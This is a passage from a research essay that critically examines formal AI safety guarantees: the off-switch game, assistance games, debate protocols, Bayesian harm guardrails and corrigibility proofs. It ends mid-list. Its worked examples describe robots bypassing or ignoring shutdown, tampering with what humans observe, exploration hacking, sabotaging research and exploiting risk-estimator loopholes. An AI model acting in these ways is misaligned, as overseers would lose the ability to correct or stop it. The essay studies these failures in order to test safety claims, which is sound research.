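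The extended frame problem is harder to avoid. A rule that looks conservative today may stop being so when its terms no longer refer to what people were worried about, as with consent. Carlsmith's Safety goal requires much less than complete alignment, but it is meant to exclude behaviours such as the manipulation of training, and "manipulation" seems at least as likely as "consent" to shift in this way.

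Spizzirri's alternative is an "open" specification that keeps changing through the system's interactions with people. A proof needs a fixed statement, so it is unclear what a theorem about such a system would prove. Spizzirri suggests verifying properties of the process by which values change. He admits that checking whether an open specification works as intended is at least as hard as checking a closed one.

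### Learning from many imperfect specifications

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) instead use many specifications and expect each to be incomplete. They call their approach Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new ones. They also study when success on some requirements carries over to others.

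The framework represents each requirement by a proxy with three parts: a loss function that scores the system's errors, a distribution of examples to test it on, and a threshold τ. The system meets the requirement if its average loss is at most τ. The aim is to minimise the probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from a distribution T over proxies.

Their example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts human steering slightly better than model B on wide, empty roads, but responds much worse to rare hazards. Model A can still have the lower average imitation loss, because hazards contribute little to the average. With separate proxies for ordinary driving and hazards, better steering on empty roads cannot make up for collisions.

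The theory is strongest on validation, which means testing a system after training. In one procedure, developers draw fresh proxies from T, draw fresh examples for each, and accept the system only if it passes every proxy. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and developers want to detect a system whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements. By the theorem, if they use 120 proxies with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in all, such a system has at most a 5% chance of passing every test, no matter how it was trained.

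For this to hold, the developers must fix the system before the test and draw the proxies independently from T. If they use the results to improve the system, they need new tests or a different analysis. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method for combining models so that the result satisfies all the training proxies. It assumes that a single model could satisfy almost every requirement with room to spare, and that the training procedure reliably finds good enough models. Value pluralism casts doubt on the first assumption, because if two requirements conflict, no such model exists. The validation theorem doesn't depend on either assumption. It remains an open question when success on the training proxies will extend to unseen ones, so developers have to test for it.

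Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that all these guarantees are relative to T. Someone has to choose T so that it represents what people want, and a thousand near-copies of one requirement would add very little. If nobody thinks to include the requirement that a database must store its clients' values, T gives it no probability, and drawing more requirements will never reveal that it is missing. Even if a requirement is included, its probability matters. A certificate that allows violations of 5% of requirements could allow the one violation that kills someone, unless T gives that requirement more than 5% of the probability. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they warn that it may miss the same things as the system it is meant to test.

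## Whether the assumptions hold, tested on the off-switch game

Even when a specification means exactly what people want, the theorem's assumptions may not apply where they use the system, as with the password lock in the care home. People have to treat different kinds of assumption differently:

- They can check some assumptions before use. An engineer can measure how far a lift travels after its motor switches off.
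- Other assumptions may stop being true later, as when the lift's brake wears, so somebody has to monitor them. Monitoring only helps if it catches the change in time and the system has a safe response that doesn't rely on the assumption that failed.
- Idealisations are assumptions that everyone knows to be false, such as a perfectly rational human. Here the useful question is how far from true they can be before the conclusion fails.

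The off-switch game is a small model of a robot that can either let a person switch it off or stop them from doing so. It has assumptions of all three kinds. Its main theorem has a very short proof, and researchers, including those who proved it, have since tried removing most of its premises.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called assistance games, in which a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a version with a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward that depends on a parameter θ, which describes the human's preferences. The human observes θ and the robot doesn't, but both know how probable each value is. At every step both players act, see what the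 other did and receive the same reward. Both therefore gain when the human teaches the robot about θ.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

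Many methods for learning from people assume that a demonstration shows someone doing the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect users to violate this assumption, because users benefit from choosing demonstrations that teach. They also acknowledged that their method for computing the best pair of strategies assumes that someone can program both players, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality".

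### Why an uncertain robot would defer

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what changes if the robot aims to serve the human and is unsure what she wants.

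The robot is considering an action whose value to her is U. It knows how probable each value of U is, but not the actual value. It has three options:

- Act without asking. This is worth E[U], the average value of U.
- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
- Defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

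Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

and deferring is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Deferring is worth 9, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. The difference of 2 is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

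If the robot is certain that U is +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it has no incentive to defer. If there is any chance that the human will wrongly refuse to let it act, deferring is worse.

Human mistakes can also stop an uncertain robot from deferring. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 9(1 − p) − 2p = 9 − 11p, which is less than the 7 from acting once p exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. So although the theorem assumes a perfectly rational human, the robot in this case still defers to one who makes some mistakes. It tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident that the action is good. If the bad outcome has a probability of 1% instead of 10%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9 − 10.1p, so the robot stops deferring when p exceeds about 2%.

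Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the same lesson from a more realistic kind of error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Designers also can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to choose useful actions.

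### Misleading answers

The short proof takes several things for granted:

1. The robot's payoff is the human's utility, and its beliefs about U are accurate.
2. The human knows whether U is positive and answers accordingly.
3. Asking costs nothing.
4. The human's answer is the robot's only source of information about U.
5. The robot maximises expected utility and can do the calculation.

A designer can often check before use how much asking a question reduces utility. In the example above, the robot would stop deferring if a question reduced it by more than 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves called the fourth premise an important limitation. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn U from that source and then decide for itself. If the source is perfect, this is worth 9, the same as deferring to a perfect human and more than deferring to a fallible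 one.

The fifth premise is an idealisation. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general, and that a robot that gives special weight to the worst case may rationally avoid information.

His main example concerns the second premise. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking her and following her answer has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. But Rob does better by not asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misleads him, for instance because she is lying or deceiving herself.

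Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to a standard result that free information never makes a rational agent expect to do worse. Neth shows that the comparison fails when answers can mislead. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then do whatever he judged best, he would never expect to do worse by listening. But with a 2% chance of a misleading answer, he would book the hotel even after she refused, so he can have an incentive to listen to her without having one to obey her.

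The robot's behavior depends on the error rate it assigns to the human, which may differ from the true rate. In the earlier example, a robot that puts p at 30% would bypass a human who never errs, while one that puts p at zero would defer to a human who is wrong 30% of the time. Designers who care most about keeping the switch usable might therefore want to give the robot the false belief that people never err. Neth doubts that they could do this and expects that a system with such a poor model of people would be bad at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

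### A human who knows less than the robot

Even a perfectly rational human can't answer correctly if she lacks the relevant facts. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, let each player see only part of the situation. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

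| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. These policies are the best pair, so an ideal assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational user.

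When the assistant bypasses its off switch, it does so for the human's benefit, and on average she gains. But this means that making an assistant serve the human's interests does not guarantee that it will never bypass its off switch. Garber and colleagues prove that two obvious remedies, giving the human more information or giving the AI less, sometimes make the AI defer less often. They also report earlier work in which an assistant had an incentive to tamper with what the human observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines such interference as choosing an action that leaves the human with less information about the state of the world than another available action would.

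### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) if the programmers make a mistake in the robot's reward function. In the paper's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is 2 or −50, and a safe one is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has a sign error, so the robot computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

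The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so nothing the human does to inform it about θ can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human's payoff is −50. This contributes −2.5 to her expected payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so her expected payoff is negative whatever instructions she gives.

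Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. Carey then tried several repairs:

- If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can expect a payoff of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid the states in which the command is available.
- If they give the robot a large reward for shutting down, it also shuts down when it is working properly, and is useless.
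- If they compensate it for the reward it loses by shutting down, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the button has a small cost. When avoiding the button brings a small benefit, it avoids the button.

None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem. The theorem requires the robot to have correct beliefs about what the human values, and the sign error makes them incorrect. Carey's objection is that a shutdown button is for emergencies in which other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the programmers having made no serious mistake in the reward function or the robot's initial beliefs. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid. He thought such a design feasible within the same framework but did not provide one. (Aran Nayebi's more recent corrigibility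 theorems make assumptions of their own.)

### Monitoring for missing preferences

Reward functions can also be wrong because they leave something out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the human's preferences from them and decides each time whether to obey. It proves that the best possible robot always obeys a perfectly rational human but sometimes disobeys a less rational one.

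This assumes that the robot's model is right. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed from the model some of the features that the human cared about. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was safer because it made the robot more obedient. For example, a robot with missing features might assume that its owner cares only about speed and cost. If she orders a slower and more expensive machine because it is quiet, no combination of those preferences explains her choice, so the robot treats it as a mistake.

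Milli and colleagues also propose a way to monitor the assumption. At first the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model would have led it to the same action. With the estimation method they use, an adequate model should nearly always lead to the same action as a person's first order. If the two match too rarely, the robot concludes that its model is probably missing something and keeps obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

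Carey found a case that this test misses. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The human always chooses the good action, and the robot appears to predict her perfectly, but after the trial period it carries out the bad one every time. The test misses this because it relies on the same faulty categories as the model it is checking. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders forever without the test detecting it.

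### Assistance games since 2025

Much recent work is about whether anyone can compute good strategies. Earlier studies used games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals in Minecraft, the block-building computer game. Their assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. In tests with a simulated player, it cut the player's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from about 71% to 80%. It also reduced the number of actions real players needed. When it built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

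This is good evidence that large assistance games are now tractable. It is much weaker evidence about off switches, since correcting a wall doesn't test whether an assistant would resist shutdown. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs an accurate model of human behaviour.

Two papers from July 2026 address other computational assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives strategies that a robot can compute while it is running, but proves them exactly optimal only for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* drops the assumption that someone programs both players together, and lets the human and the assistant learn their strategies separately. Its efficient algorithms have an approximation factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and the paper proves that no efficient algorithm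 can guarantee a better factor unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

Other researchers have changed the game itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it from a single decision to many states, in each of which the AI either acts or asks for oversight. The AI asks because of rewards it has learned, so the game doesn't need to assume built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. It does need to assume that the learned rewards favour asking when the AI should ask. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot can block or cause its own shutdown, and the goal is a design in which it does neither. Allowing incomplete preferences, as the title proposes, would relax the assumption that people can rank every pair of outcomes, but the paper's shutdown game uses a single utility model.

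### "Provably beneficial AI"

Russell has used the off-switch result to argue for what he calls provably beneficial AI. His slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019) present it as "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial", without stating beside the theorem the assumption that the human is rational. Another set, on TU Wien's website, gives three principles: the robot's goal is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain what they are, and human behaviour provides evidence about them. That set also includes the line "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" With Carey's sign error, a better AI may produce a worse outcome, because a more capable robot would find more ways around the button.

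Russell and his co-authors can reasonably reply that they identified uncertainty as the source of deference and never offered a finished design. In the off-switch paper, they compare their model to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract game meant to stand in for more complicated situations. They leave faulty models to future work and describe their results as "far from the end of the story". In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell says, "I think under certain assumptions we can prove" that people will be happy with the result. He also co-wrote several of the papers that relax those assumptions, including the ones on disobedience and on partial information.

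The reply answers the charge that the paper claimed to have solved the shutdown problem, but it doesn't justify the unqualified slide. It also leaves out half of the paper's explanation, which is that deference comes from uncertainty together with the assumption that the human is good at acting on her preferences. Carey's example shows that the robot must also be uncertain about whether its proposed action is a bad idea, since it can be unsure about θ and still have no doubt about what to do.

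Neth accepts the broad idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along, but argues that interesting guarantees require strong assumptions, so they may not apply to real systems. Weaker assumptions apply widely but prove little. He also argues that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. If answers can mislead the robot, designers must instead give it the right initial beliefs about people's preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

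Neth allows that some assumptions may be "just right", and the example with p suggests what they might look like. Assuming that the robot puts the human's error rate below 18% is much weaker than assuming perfect rationality, and it still guarantees that the robot defers. But the 18% threshold depends on the probabilities the robot assigns to +10 and −20, so a designer would have to know those as well, and they can change as the robot learns.

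## What debate, Bayesian and corrigibility guarantees assume

The off-switch game works best when the person knows better than the robot whether its proposal is good. Often she doesn't, for instance when an AI has written a very long contract or a large piece of software. Debate, a training method meant for such tasks, has two AI systems argue before a person who could not have judged the work alone. Other researchers try to bound the probability that an AI's next action does harm, or to design agents that accept correction regardless of their other goals.

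### Debaters with unlimited computing power

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that said the most true and useful things. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

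The debate theorem replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem covers PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. For every problem in PSPACE, there is an H for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

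The proof takes one step. By a known result, the answer to a PSPACE question q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has a winning strategy, meaning she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H accepts.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it, her opponent Bob points to the upper half, which has only 10. She then splits that half, Bob picks the part with the false count, and they repeat this until, after about seven rounds, she is claiming that a single composite number is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and test whether that one number is prime.

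For primes of up to 100 digits, the debate would take only about 330 rounds. But Alice and Bob would have to know the right counts, and the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite would need around 10^50 steps to find them. The theorem assumes that the debaters can compute these counts and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without error.

Irving and colleagues call these complexity results "analogies only". They worry that judges may favour what they already believe, and that training may cycle, with both agents becoming honest, losing the ability to expose lies, and then one of them lying again. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs that could see the whole image chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right on 59.4% of images when the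 pixels were random and on 88.9% when the debaters chose them. Its accuracy with debaters was lower, at 74.4%, if the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. Debate can therefore help a weak judge, at least when the debaters cannot fake the evidence and the judge cannot be swayed by emotion.

### Making honesty affordable

A guarantee for debaters with unlimited computing power is of little use if honest debaters with ordinary computers lose. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the assumption of unlimited computing power for the honest debater. They represent human judgement as an oracle O, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question. Suppose a procedure solves a problem in T steps, some of which consult O. They prove that a debate protocol exists in which the honest debater wins using about T log T steps,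 even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of times the judge consults O doesn't grow with T.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of the procedure, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice is honest, any step Bob names will pass the check. If her result is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself.

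People's judgements vary, so a second theorem lets the oracle O answer at random with fixed probabilities. Tiny errors in those probabilities could add up over a long procedure. To prevent this, the theorem requires M to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if each of the oracle's probabilities changes by at most s, the probability that M answers "yes" changes by at most Ks. The judge then accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

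One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects. The judge asks human raters whether the study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

The number of judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the procedure, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it constant when K is constant. But with K = 1 and the numbers in their protocol as written, checking one disputed step still takes about 20 million samples of human judgement. Proofs often use larger constants than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

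They also checked this theorem in Lean, which leaves little room for a mistake in the mathematics. The program can't check whether people resemble O. The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that they can write out reasoning which a person could have checked in full, given enough time. What happens when people are simply wrong about some of the questions is left as an open problem. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether a single AI can prove the results of such computations without an opponent.)

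### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so it would be better if Alice could break a claim into subclaims and expand only the one in dispute. But this allows obfuscated arguments, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. A quick test tells both debaters that x is composite, so Bob knows she is lying. But he loses the debate because he cannot say which range contains a factor, since nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers.

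In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob estimate the probability that each subclaim is true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a subclaim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever she picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1 and her reward, which is proportional to his error, is small.

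The theorem has two parts. A(x) is Alice's answer to question x, L(x) is the correct answer, d is the depth of the debate, and ρ measures stability, as explained below.

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with a bounded amount of extra computing power who holds her average reward to at most P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η. Making η smaller costs Bob more computation.

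If Alice is right on only 80% of questions, Bob can limit her to little more than 80% of what an honest Alice could earn.

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts produce only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning it would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being discredited and the conclusion certainly falls, so ρ is 4. A mathematical argument with ten necessary steps is more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, each step has a 1/10 chance of being wrong and the argument certainly fails, so ρ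 is 10.

If the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, she loses even when she is right. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, because it rejects arguments it can't evaluate. The 2025 paper suggests sending exact mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and keeping debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Stability also affects training speed. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, a simple recursive debate might need 10^5 = 100,000 attempts before Bob finds the flaw by chance. With ρ = 4, the new protocol gives a useful training signal after roughly 4^5, or about 1,000 attempts. However, the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, and this factor exceeds a billion when q = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant, which limits how far ρ can fall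 below it.

A corollary guarantees that Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions in equilibrium, when she has committed to a strategy and neither debater could do much better. Her strategy and Bob's must both come within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best available payoff, and the conditions on her arguments may fail on at most that same fraction of questions. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and a target of 95% accuracy (ε = 0.01), the tolerance is 0.01/4,096, or about 2.4 in a million. It is hard to see how anyone would check that a trained neural network is so close to equilibrium.

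An early preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false, and three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem shows that the rewards push debaters towards correct answers on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right in each debate.

### What a developer would still have to show

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out what would have to be true for debate training to make a real system safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. A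 safety case, meaning a structured argument that the system is safe enough for this use, would rest on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use, because developers keep training it.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

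The debate theorem is evidence for part of the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but somebody still has to show that the process gives true answers. People might share a bias that no debate corrects, or Alice might use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another in the next. Earlier protocols with cross-examination can catch this change of meaning, but prover-estimator debate does not.

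For the first claim, a proof can show that suitable debaters exist, but not that training will find them. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids certain winning moves during training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. They list possible ways to detect this, but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out and call it a major gap.

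The fourth claim depends on the error rate, the number of bad actions that sabotage takes, and the stakes. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, for an average of 10. If sabotage takes 100 bad actions, the agent is very unlikely to manage it in one run. If it takes only one, the error rate offers no protection. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chose each error to do as much damage as possible, and they rely on resets to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. In a high-stakes setting, where a single mistake could be disastrous, they say that the third and fourth claims fail.

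They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases, including this kind, from the standpoint of older safety-critical industries. It argues that these cases use the term "safety case" but pay too little attention to managing hazards over a system's whole life. The criticism partly applies to this sketch, which is built around a theorem about training, though the sketch does include continued training and threat modelling.

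Implementation correctness is the weakest of the three links between theorem and world for debate, because the theorem describes players in equilibrium and developers have only a network that did well in training. Grounding adequacy is the second weakest, since these theorems define "correct" as what human judgement would support, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure.

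### Bounding the probability of harm

A second approach uses a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the probability that each action will do harm before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how to make the estimate an upper bound on the true risk when nobody knows which theory of the world is right.

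A Bayesian guardrail is like a committee of experts in which one has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of the risk is dangerous because the other experts may pull the average below the correct estimate. Using the highest estimate is safe because it is at least as high as the correct expert's. But with enough experts, someone will always predict disaster, so the guardrail has to exclude theories that the evidence has made implausible without excluding the true one.

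A Bayesian system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it on the data D to get a posterior probability. Write τ* for the true theory. The argument goes as follows:

1. When a new observation z arrives, the odds of a wrong theory τ against τ* are multiplied by P(z|τ)/P(z|τ*). Averaged over what τ* would really produce, this factor is at most 1, because the P(z|τ*) terms cancel and leave a sum of the probabilities P(z|τ). So the odds against the truth do not grow on average.
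2. A quantity that starts positive, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Applied to 1/P(τ*|D), this means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ·P(τ*).
3. Rank the theories by posterior. Keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. That total is at most 1, so if α is less than δ·P(τ*), the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.
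4. The highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is then at least as high as the risk predicted by the true one.

Writing H for harm and x for the proposed action, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ max P(H | x, τ, D), taken over the theories τ that remain in the set.

Suppose a laboratory robot proposes to heat a mixture, and there are three theories about what will happen, each with a prior of 1/3.

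| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% |
| B | 0.09 | 5% |
| C | 0.01 | 60% |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is about 2%. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. Setting α = 0.015 excludes theory C and gives a bound of 5%. For 98% confidence, α must be below about 0.0067. Setting α = 0.006 includes theory C and raises the bound to 60%. On the same evidence, a laboratory that forbids risks above 10% would allow the action at 95% confidence and block it at 98%.

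A simpler version of the theorem covers independent and identically distributed observations. The posterior then converges on the true theory, and after some number of observations N, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm gives an upper bound on harm. But the theorem shows only that such an N exists and doesn't give its value, so it can't be used to determine when a guardrail has enough data. The observations an acting agent collects are also not usually independent and identically distributed, because its actions affect what it observes.

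### A missing theory or a miscalculated one

The bound requires the true theory to be among those considered. Suppose the mixture contains an impurity that none of the three theories includes, and the true probability of harm is 90%. The calculation still gives 5%, and choosing α more carefully will not help. Bengio and colleagues point out that, in the simpler setting, the posterior will converge on whichever available theories are closest to the truth. But closeness is measured by how well a theory predicts the observations overall, so a theory can score very well and still be badly wrong about a rare explosion, which contributes little to the score.

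Even if the true theory is on the list, someone has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. This is easy with three equally likely theories. With 1,024, as in the paper's experiment, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the guardrail must then take into account some very implausible theories that predict harm.

The bound also requires an accurate posterior. Suppose the exact posteriors in the example are 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03, and the figures in the table are the program's approximations. With α = 0.015, the exact calculation keeps theory C and gives a bound of 60%, but the approximate one drops it and gives 5%. An error of two percentage points in one posterior has divided the bound by twelve. Bengio and colleagues plan to estimate these quantities with neural networks, and they list the effect of approximation errors among six open problems. They also ask how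 to prevent the agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator. That would be worse than random error, because the agent would be searching for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

The guardrails were tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much, so that profit conflicts with safety. In this test, the true theory was always on the list and the program could compute the posterior. With a small α, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment fairly illustrates the trade-off between profit and safety, but it gives little reason to think that the worst-case method is better at settings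 anyone would want to use.

The bound also applies to only one action at a time, so a threshold that looks safe for one decision may be too risky for a long task. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, has about a 93% chance of dying.

The specification also has a grounding problem. Bengio and colleagues leave the process that would produce data about harm to future work. They consider two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the system records harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the recording works, but if it fails, the data favour the theory about records. A small enough α helps because it makes the set very likely to contain both theories until the first failure. If the theory about harm itself counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

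Much of the same group has since proposed a larger design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that would generate theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them, with explicit uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail on agents that do have goals. Using a predictor without goals might remove one reason to distrust the risk estimates, namely that they could be skewed toward letting an action go ahead. The predictor would still need the right theory among its candidates and a good approximation to the posterior. For now I think the weakest link in this framework is the applicability of its assumptions, because outside a toy problem nobody knows how to confirm that the candidates include the right theory.

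### Ranking obedience above the task

Corrigibility proofs require less understanding of the world. They are meant to show that an agent will accept correction even when resisting would help it do its task better. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist when authorised people change its goals. He proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but says that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break it.

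Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the agent's single reward with five separate utility terms. In order of priority, they reward the agent for:

1. deferring to human commands
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
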